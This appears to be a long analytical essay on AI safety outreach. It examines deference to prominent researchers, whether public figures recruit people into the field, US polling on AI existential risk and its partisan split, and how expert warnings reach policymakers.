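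Someone who has studied a question for a week should defer somewhat to someone who has studied it for ten years. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* also allows that people may do useful work without their own view of why AI is dangerous. An engineer can fix a security flaw, for example, without an opinion on extinction. Deference becomes a problem when people present someone else's estimate as their own.

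Members of the field often criticise their leaders, as its defenders point out, and few fields publish so many complaints about themselves. McLean's respondents attacked Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI under their own names, Buck Shlegeris told readers to skip the policy chapters of Yudkowsky's book, and Krueger explained on LessWrong itself why some academics think its users are ignorant and overconfident. But most of these critics accept that AI poses an existential risk, so debate on the forums may test the details of that belief better than the belief itself. The AI Alignment Forum also admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members.

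The field also depends less on a few thinkers now, and more of its researchers run experiments. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that 2024 was a record year for new organisations and that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. A researcher who disagrees with a leading donor therefore has more employers and funders to turn to, though attention and money still concentrate around a few names.

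Experiments probably protect the field's research from deference to prominent researchers better than they protect its risk estimates. Anyone with access to a model can find that a famous colleague was wrong about how it behaves, but no experiment so far can show that the colleague's risk estimate should have been 5% instead of 50%.

### A proposed code for research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed stricter rules for deciding which research to believe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research can tolerate occasional failures but that safety research can't, because a system that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still cause a disaster. He sets out eight principles that would change how researchers work:

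- Before a study, researchers would register their hypotheses and how they plan to analyse the data.
- Before publication, they would release their code, data and models, unless they could document why that would be dangerous.
- For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result, and critics' reports would appear alongside the paper.
- They would report failed experiments, label conjecture clearly, and keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know.

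A claim's standing would then depend more on the tests it had survived and less on who had made it.

Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their own limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. This suggests that such checks are uncommon, but with so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the coding himself.

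A team that followed the code would have to wait for hostile reviewers and so publish later than its rivals, which is a serious drawback for people who think they have only a few years. Navaie recognises that nobody wants to go first, and treats adoption as a problem that institutions have to solve together. The concentration of money that critics dislike could help, because a handful of donors and government institutes could make following the code a condition of funding.

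Even if everyone adopted the code, it would apply only to research papers. It would not require an outside check of a probability that a famous researcher gives in an interview, or of a date in a widely read scenario, and these are the claims that newcomers are most likely to borrow.

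## Do public voices bring people into the field?

Many newcomers take their opinions from famous researchers, but those researchers may not have brought them into the field. Before someone works on AI safety, they have to hear of the problem, take it seriously, learn the necessary skills and find a job. To show that a public figure brought people in, a study would have to follow them through these steps and estimate what they would have done if they had never heard that figure's warnings. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the field's well-known figures.

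A huge audience can produce very few recruits. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people watch an interview, one in a thousand looks for training, and one in twenty of those applies to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. MATS would receive 50 applications. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026, or 5.7%, so about three of the 50 would get a place. If MATS would have filled those places anyway, the three only displace three other applicants, and the field gains at most the difference in ability between them.

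### How fast the field has grown

The usual estimate is that 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Both years' estimates come from adding up the approximate staff of every AI safety organisation that a web search could find, which in 2025 meant 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

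This method misses several Chinese groups, as well as people who work on safety at a university or company that doesn't use the label. For example, the list counts 10 people at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, though someone there put the figure at about 18. The method also overcounts some groups. The list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though one of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to advanced AI. Some of the growth since 2022 may reflect a more thorough search.

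The timing only partly supports the idea that famous voices caused the field's growth. Technical staff numbers began to climb quickly around 2020, three years before Hinton and Bengio went public. Non-technical work began growing faster around 2023, but by then ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and new employers were appearing. Three government bodies founded in 2023 and 2024 (Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart) account for about 135 of the workers, almost a fifth of the increase since 2022. If public warnings helped persuade governments to open these offices, they may have enlarged the field more by creating jobs than by making people want to work in it.

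Particular events are also hard to match to later growth because the field responds slowly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which documents 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention seldom move together and that one often lags the other by years.

### What people say brought them in

The largest surveys on this question cover effective altruists, many of whom work on poverty or animal welfare. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5% from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. The 2024 survey had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and the corresponding figures were 17.9%, 15.8% and 12.7%.

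Public figures recruit people into effective altruism, but mostly by talking about subjects other than AI. Among people in the 2024 survey who named the author who had introduced them, 35% named the philosopher Peter Singer, best known for writing on poverty and animals, and 19% named William MacAskill. Only 4% named Eliezer Yudkowsky, though some of his readers probably answered LessWrong instead. Of the 136 people who first heard of the movement on a podcast, half were listening to the writer Sam Harris. Three people discovered it through articles about the FTX scandal.

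The person who introduces someone to effective altruism may also have nothing to do with their later decision to work on AI. Earlier analyses found that about 60% of the members who now prioritise the long-term future, a group that includes most of those worried about AI, used to prioritise another cause.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a group closer to the relevant one: people who did or might do "longtermist" work, meaning work to benefit the distant future. Personal contacts such as friends and relatives played some part in 79 of 217 first encounters with these ideas (36%). Only about 2% of respondents mentioned a podcast, and university or school classes introduced more people than Nick Bostrom's work did. Half of the respondents had come across the ideas by age 20.

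The division between friends and famous authors depends partly on the judgement of the analyst, who read each person's story and decided what had mattered most. If a friend casually recommended a book and the reader loved it, the analyst credited the book. Respondents were also recalling events from about five years earlier, on average, and a book may be easier to remember than the conversation that led to it.

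The results also depend on who fills in the survey. In the 2024 effective altruism survey, 80,000 Hours' share of first introductions falls from 15.8% to 11.5% when the people it had sent to the survey are left out. Half of Open Phil's respondents had first encountered the ideas by 2015, so their accounts can't show what effect the warnings of 2023 had.

The evidence on AI safety researchers themselves comes mostly from small samples. In the interviews behind *How to become an AI safety researcher*, three people named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an important influence on their decision to enter the field, and three named articles by 80,000 Hours. The best sign that one popular presenter can attract many people comes from an early 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety. Its organiser, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, guessed from the timing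 of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who explains the subject on YouTube.

However, when MATS advertised on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels in 2023, it did not immediately see a large influx of applicants. It isn't surprising that many more people in the same audience answered a survey than applied to MATS, since a survey takes a few minutes and some MATS mentors set applicants difficult research questions.

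### Do applications rise after public events?

MATS has the longest published series of application numbers. The winter 2023–24 figure comes from its review of that programme, and the rest come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026).

| Programme | Applications |
|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
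| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Interest has grown. Summer programmes attract more people than winter ones, so it is fairest to compare summers, and applications to MATS's summer programmes rose by 23% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. But in summer 2026 MATS also reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of leaving this to each mentor's group, and the change may have encouraged more people to apply.

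These totals are too coarse to show the effect of a book or a resignation. Weekly numbers would be much more useful, especially if programmes asked applicants what had prompted them to apply. Jacob Coxon's thread would make a good test because it reached a very large audience on a known date, 8 September 2026. But every programme in the table had chosen its fellows before then, and comparable figures for the following weeks do not seem to be public.

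Even a surge of applicants that September would have joined an already long queue. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated the day after Coxon's thread, describes a single fellowship turning away hundreds of people. AI safety organisations mainly lack senior managers and experienced researchers who can supervise beginners. Another thousand student applications would let MATS choose more carefully, but it still couldn't train many more people.

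A famous scientist might therefore help the field most by persuading established colleagues to join. The available evidence isn't encouraging. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in the 2022 AI Impacts data, researchers with at most five years' experience were more sympathetic to the field than their seniors. Warnings may appeal most to early-career researchers, whom the field already has in abundance. But the survey predates Hinton's warning, and senior researchers may care more about his opinion than students do.

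Organisations that pay for publicity have a strong reason to find out whether it works, but they still can't say with any precision. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports over three million views for a video about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours has estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. With a hundredfold range, the same video could be very valuable or nearly useless. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch compare channels by minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. That is a reasonable way to compare videos, but it doesn't measure whether viewers go on to careers in the field.

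80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements from its job board, although the board was also sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024. The placements show that people used the board to find work, but not whether a video, a friend or a famous scientist first made them want that work.

### How many would have come anyway?

The most useful figures come from an introductory course on AI alignment that the training organisation BlueDot Impact ran in 2022. By 2024, 123 of its participants (37%) were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. After reviewing people's earlier career plans and later survey answers, the organisers estimated that only 20 of the additional 105 would not have been working in the field without the course.

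That estimate is uncertain, but its being low makes it more believable, because the organisers had an interest in a high number. MATS found something similar when it asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the programme. About 24% expected to be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% with one.

If a months-long course is decisive for a fifth of the people who seem to have entered the field because of it, the share for a single book or interview is probably lower. Counting all the AI safety researchers who have read *Superintelligence* will greatly overstate how many the book recruited, because people already drawn to the subject are the most likely to read it. But a warning can also lead someone to a course they would never have looked for, and then the course gets the credit.

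### Famous scientists and careers in other sciences

The evidence from other sciences has the same weaknesses. Students who watched Carl Sagan's *Cosmos* said they wanted to be scientists, but that doesn't show they became scientists. In 2018 the Geena Davis Institute, which studies women in the media, surveyed American women about Dana Scully, the doctor and FBI agent in the television series *The X-Files*. Half of those who knew the character said she had increased their interest in science and technology. But the company behind the series was a partner in the research, and girls who already liked science may have been more eager to watch.

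Randomised experiments give better evidence, but they test the effect of meeting ordinary scientists. Thomas Breda and colleagues sent women with scientific backgrounds to give one-hour talks to randomly chosen French secondary school classes. High-achieving girls in their final year became more likely to enrol in selective, male-dominated science courses. A short visit can therefore change what someone studies, at least when students meet the speaker in person and are about to choose their courses. This is consistent with the effective altruism surveys, which found personal contacts important, but it is weak evidence about the effect of seeing a Nobel laureate on television.

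### Whom do the warnings put off?

Surveys of people who joined a field leave out those who heard a warning and stayed away. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They also worry that people who doubt forecasts of extinction will come to resist safety measures in general. In their review of mostly peer-reviewed research, they found a great deal of work on practical problems, such as making systems harder to fool, which researchers can do without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

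But existential risk motivated many of the people who joined the field. Everyone interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* knew effective altruism or the rationalist community around LessWrong, and most were active in at least one of them. Talk of extinction may have attracted people from those communities who would otherwise have done something else, but it may also have given everyone else the impression that the field wasn't for them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review shows that many researchers work on safety without the extinction argument, so this second group could be large, but it doesn't show that the argument drove any of them away.

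Before the warnings of 2023, unfamiliarity was a bigger obstacle to recruitment than distaste. Only 39% of the close to 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. Asked whether they would work on it, some said they would or had already tried, while others felt unqualified. Public voices have surely raised that 39%, and this is probably their clearest contribution to recruitment. For the step after awareness, Marius Hobbhahn, who had talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety, recommended explaining the problem rather than trying to convert people, and giving them papers that other academics already respected.

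Public channels also reach some groups better than others. In the 2024 effective altruism survey, about a quarter of women had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men. Men were almost twice as likely as women to have first heard of it through a podcast. A field that relied on podcasts for recruits could end up with an even higher share of men, even if the podcasts offended no one.

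An experiment could settle part of the argument over whether talking about existential risk brings people into the field. A fellowship could randomly assign machine learning students to receive an invitation about either extinction or making AI systems reliable, then compare who applied and who was still in the field a few years later.

### Warnings that recruit for the other side

Ambitious engineers can also take a warning that AI may soon outthink everyone as a sign that such a machine is possible. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have had a motive to say this, since Yudkowsky wanted to shut down OpenAI's work, but he was in a position to know. Several of the experts McLean interviewed also said that one of the field's mistakes was helping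 to create AI companies.

Some people join AI companies to make them safer. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* objected that a video warning about AI led viewers towards job listings at the companies building it. The commenter thought this had weakened university research on safety, because idealistic people who might have accepted an academic salary could now justify taking a much larger one. People who join a company's safety team still count towards the field's growth, but engineers whom a warning inspired to build more powerful models don't. A survey of AI safety researchers would miss those engineers, so someone would have to ask the companies' other employees what first interested them in AI.

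## Have public warnings changed public opinion, and along party lines?

Most people who hear a warning about AI will never consider working on the problem, but the warning may change their view of AI or of the people who build it. American pollsters have tracked opinion about AI fairly closely but have asked much less about the researchers who issue the warnings.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

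The closest measure of the AI safety field's standing is a comparison of AI scientists with other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed national samples of 1,500 to 1,750 American adults. Their scale covered five factors, which were whether scientists seem credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their science corrects its mistakes and benefits people. Respondents rated 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable. The table shows the averages for six of the items.

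| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but trust them much less. AI scientists' lowest score concerned the fear of unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues emphasise, but they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness. Their trust score of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the average respondent neither trusted nor distrusted them.

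"AI scientists" are not the same as AI safety researchers. A respondent might picture an engineer at a chatbot company, and most people who build AI don't work on safety. Someone convinced by Geoffrey Hinton would have good reason to give AI scientists a low mark for unintended consequences, so a low score could mean that the warnings had worked. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample to rate AI safety researchers separately. Walter and colleagues first asked about AI in February 2024, too late to measure the effect of the 2023 warnings, and the overall ratings hardly changed over the following year.

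Politics made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. By comparison, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher in 2025. Ideology and choice of news outlets together accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, but only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. Ideology also helped predict who wanted the federal government to fund climate science, but not who wanted it to fund AI research. Walter and colleagues concluded that AI had not been politicised, "at least yet".

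### What one talk changed

Better evidence that a public voice can change people's minds comes from a single event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

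*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by one answer category, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only six points, to 57%, because three in five people did not change their answer.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by ten points among people with moderate knowledge and by three among those who had read or heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

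Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before. But the group is too small to support strong conclusions. Even if experts raised their estimates as often as the next most knowledgeable group did (22% of the time), there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so.

The study has other weaknesses. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book, so he had an interest in the result, though he and Kestin reported the experts' answers and discussed most of the study's limits themselves. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The study had no comparison group and didn't survey the audience again a month later. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. The results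 show that a sympathetic audience can change its views quickly, but very few Americans will spend an hour listening to someone make this case.

### Which polls can show a change?

A poll can show a change in opinion only if the pollster has asked a similar group the same question before. The Pew Research Center has the longest such series, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023, barely moved over the next few years, and was 52% again in June 2026.

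The warnings of 2023 may have contributed to that jump, but so may ChatGPT, and the series doesn't show how much each contributed. The total was flat when *AI 2027* and Soares's book appeared, which is evidence against the idea that each new warning makes the public more worried.

Although the total stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The younger group's worry may be more about jobs than extinction. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

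YouGov (2025) asked a more relevant question, whether people are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. The June poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll was of similar size, the margin of error for the change is nearly six points, so the rise was barely larger than chance could produce.

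Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news, and their headline figures were much higher:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".
- In a poll for Politico, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives the figure as 63%.
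- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Quinnipiac's 73% is 30 points higher than YouGov's 43% from 15 months earlier, but much of the difference could come from the wording. In 2023 YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In another YouGov poll that summer, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, as the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports. More people agree that something could happen someday than say it worries them. Early in 2026 YouGov changed the question to ask about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones either, because some respondents were probably thinking of nuclear weapons.

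The few questions that allow a comparison show little effect from that September's warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. In an Associated Press poll in October, 64% said it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But opinion on the pace of AI was already so negative that another warning could do little to change it.

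But Americans have become more distrustful of the AI industry. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, after two years of slow improvement. By September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is awkward for the AI safety field because some of those leaders are among its best-known voices.

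Most people also want weaker limits on AI than the field's boldest advocates do. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That 30% is a large minority, given that many people found Eliezer Yudkowsky's stricter proposal outlandish in 2023, but a single poll can't show whether he persuaded any of those respondents.

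### How climate opinion split

Climate change shows how much a scientific question can divide the public. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* cites a 2024 Yale survey of 890 registered voters in which 93% of liberal Democrats but only 26% of conservative Republicans thought clean energy should be a high priority for the president and Congress.

The usual explanation is that people follow elite cues, using the positions of trusted leaders or parties as a shortcut to forming their own. Few voters can assess a climate model, so they rely on politicians they already support. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) says they can do this "mechanically", with little regard for whether the politician is right. But scientists and journalists were also talking about the climate in those years, and several studies have tried to separate their influence from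 that of politicians.

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle and his co-authors tracked Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 alongside factors that might explain it. Statements by political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed those statements and the economy. Efforts to give the public scientific information had a minimal effect. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle extended the analysis to 2001–2013 and found that scientific information had no effect.

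The two analyses share a researcher and most of their years, so the second is only partly independent confirmation. Weather mattered in the second but not in the first, which suggests that results from such short series depend on how researchers build the model. Orchinik and colleagues also found, in an experiment on agreement among climate scientists, that scientific information can change minds when people read it, though most people probably never see it outside an experiment.

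Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives were simply hostile to science. Many American conservatives doubt both evolution and human-caused climate change, although scientists accept both. Tesler found that how much political news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of scientists wouldn't produce that difference, which makes more sense if conservatives learned their climate doubts from political news.

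Conservatives may have been reacting against Democrats as much as following their own leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic politicians' support for climate science caused a Republican backlash. The timing supports their argument. According to Big Think, increases in Democratic messages came before increases in Republican scepticism, while changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the messages. Merkley and Stecula also showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement of the scientific consensus with a message from a Democrat or a Republican, and again found that politicians' messages could make some people more sceptical.

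Politicians therefore seem to have driven the split more than scientists or journalists did. Scientists may still have had a large indirect effect, since Democratic politicians presumably learned about the problem from them. Public opinion does not always divide along party lines. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to Covid-19, argues that people avoid polarisation only when political leaders signal that they agree with each other.

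### Is AI following the same path?

In September 2026 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported a split between liberals and conservatives that had not existed three years earlier. The table also shows three Pew questions, which compare Democrats and Republicans instead. The figures on concern about AI in daily life come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and those on confidence come from Gottfried and colleagues.

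| Question | Period | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 to 2026 | 42% to 61% | 45% to 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 to 2026 | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% |

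On all four questions, the left became more worried or distrustful relative to the right. The warnings of 2023 probably did not cause this shift by themselves, because they were already well known when YouGov found liberals and conservatives almost equally concerned. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans still had equally little confidence in AI companies.

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and his administration has favoured building AI quickly with less regulation. The Washington Times (2026) links that change to a widening gap in a poll of company reputations, where Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies were roughly the same in 2024 and far apart two years later. Trump has also opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Republicans may be adopting his position, and Democrats may be reacting against him. The large drop in Democrats'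 confidence that the government can regulate AI probably reflects their view of Trump more than their view of AI.

Elite cues fit this pattern well, but nobody has tested them on AI the way Merkley and Stecula tested them on climate. Liberals may also have become more concerned because of lost jobs, or because they now associate AI with unpopular billionaires. YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026 don't show when the gap opened.

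Republicans became much more doubtful about climate science, but conservatives are about as worried that AI will end humanity as they were in 2023, which should encourage the field. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey conducted in February and March, found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 7% of Republicans thought it had done too much. In the Associated Press poll that October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

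Democrats consider the risks of AI more serious than Republicans do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

### Do the surveys contradict each other?

Walter and colleagues' finding that AI was hardly politicised and YouGov's 17-point gap come from surveys that measured different things. Liberals rated AI scientists more favourably than conservatives did in Walter and colleagues' survey, and were more afraid of AI in YouGov's. These results are compatible, since a liberal can respect AI scientists and fear what they are building.

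The surveys were also 19 months apart. Walter and colleagues collected their last answers in February 2025, about a month after Trump took office. A small gap at one moment can mean that politics doesn't matter to an issue, or that two groups' views are moving in opposite directions and happen to be close at the time. Pew's figures look like the second case. Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2023, but the parties were level by June 2025 because Republicans had become less concerned and Democrats more so. The gap in Walter and colleagues' ratings shrank from 0.48 to 0.28 points in a year, which could be part of the same movement. If liberals kept losing faith in AI scientists faster than conservatives did, the gap would eventually reverse. Repeating the survey would show whether it has.

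If public opinion on AI follows the same course as opinion on climate change, it matters a good deal which politicians take up the warnings. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that a scientist who appears mainly beside Democrats may lose Republican listeners without saying anything partisan, because those listeners take the Democrats' presence as a cue. This gives some support to the campaigners who disliked Hinton's political digs in front of Bernie Sanders. It also suggests a limit to their advice, since a researcher who avoids partisan remarks still can't stop a party from adopting or attacking the cause.

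### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) are the best test of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risk, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

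Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also became slightly more convinced that AI could cause present harms, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem more dangerous in general.

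In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction stories thought present harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, so it may have been chance. The paper's title is a little firmer than these mixed results support, but a large distraction effect now seems unlikely, at least from reading a few headlines.

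Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Years of famous people talking about extinction had not made it the public's main worry about AI.

The experiments can't show whether existential-risk stories distract institutions from present harms. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this distinction and leaves open how existential-risk stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the number of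 hearings and grants that went to present harms before and after 2023.

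## How do public warnings reach policymakers?

Legislators see public warnings in the news, but they also hear from witnesses, expert panels, staff, lobbyists and voters. A researcher's claim can change considerably before it appears in an official text. Governments also usually have other reasons to act.

### Routes into government

Researchers reach policymakers most directly by advising them. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified together about AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee. Academics may be most useful to legislators when a subject is new. In a draft study of academic testimony, Dye argues that universities reward people for working on problems other experts avoid, so academics have something to offer when an unfamiliar issue comes up. If so, academic AI researchers could lose some of this advantage as companies and lobby groups develop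 their own expertise.

Official reports work more slowly. A government asks a panel to summarise the evidence, and officials can then cite the panel instead of one famous scientist. Staff and advisers are harder to study because they work in private, but an aide who understands AI can decide which warnings a legislator reads.

Warnings can also reach politicians through voters and the press. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public posted more about AI in general or its economic promise, members of Congress tended to do the same afterwards. Public posts about ethical and social risks had no such effect. People who post about AI are not typical voters, and the data predate ChatGPT. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that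 public alarm about AI is enough to make Congress concerned.

### Haas's epistemic communities and Pielke's honest broker

The political scientist Peter Haas explained in 1992 why governments sometimes follow experts. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When officials face a technical problem they don't understand, often after a crisis, they turn to such a network for an explanation. Some of its members may also take government jobs.

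One of Haas's cases was the group of scientists and officials who pressed for limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even in that case, experts were only part of the reason governments adopted limits. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, supported international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed on the treaty that set them.

The AI safety field only partly fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members share a concern about catastrophe, but they disagree about how it would happen and whether to slow AI development or stop it. Equally eminent scientists outside the field reject the concern altogether, so an official who prefers not to act can find an expert who supports that position.

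Roger Pielke, another political scientist, asked what experts should do once officials are listening. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he described two roles. An issue advocate argues for one policy and so narrows the choices, while an honest broker sets out a range of options and what each would probably do. Pielke thought both roles were legitimate, but he objected to scientists who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thought honest brokering usually takes a committee, because one person can hardly represent every view.

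### What gets a legislator's attention?

In late 2021 two political scientists at Purdue University, Schiff and Schiff, tested whether US state legislators respond better to expert information or to stories. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of about 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails gave facts about AI and included a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. A control group received background on the think tank and a link to its website instead. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar.

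Emails that told a story raised legislators' engagement by 30% relative to the control email, and emails with expert information did about as well. If 100 out of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 130 would have engaged with a story. Emails about ethical harm did as well as emails about economic competition. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond.

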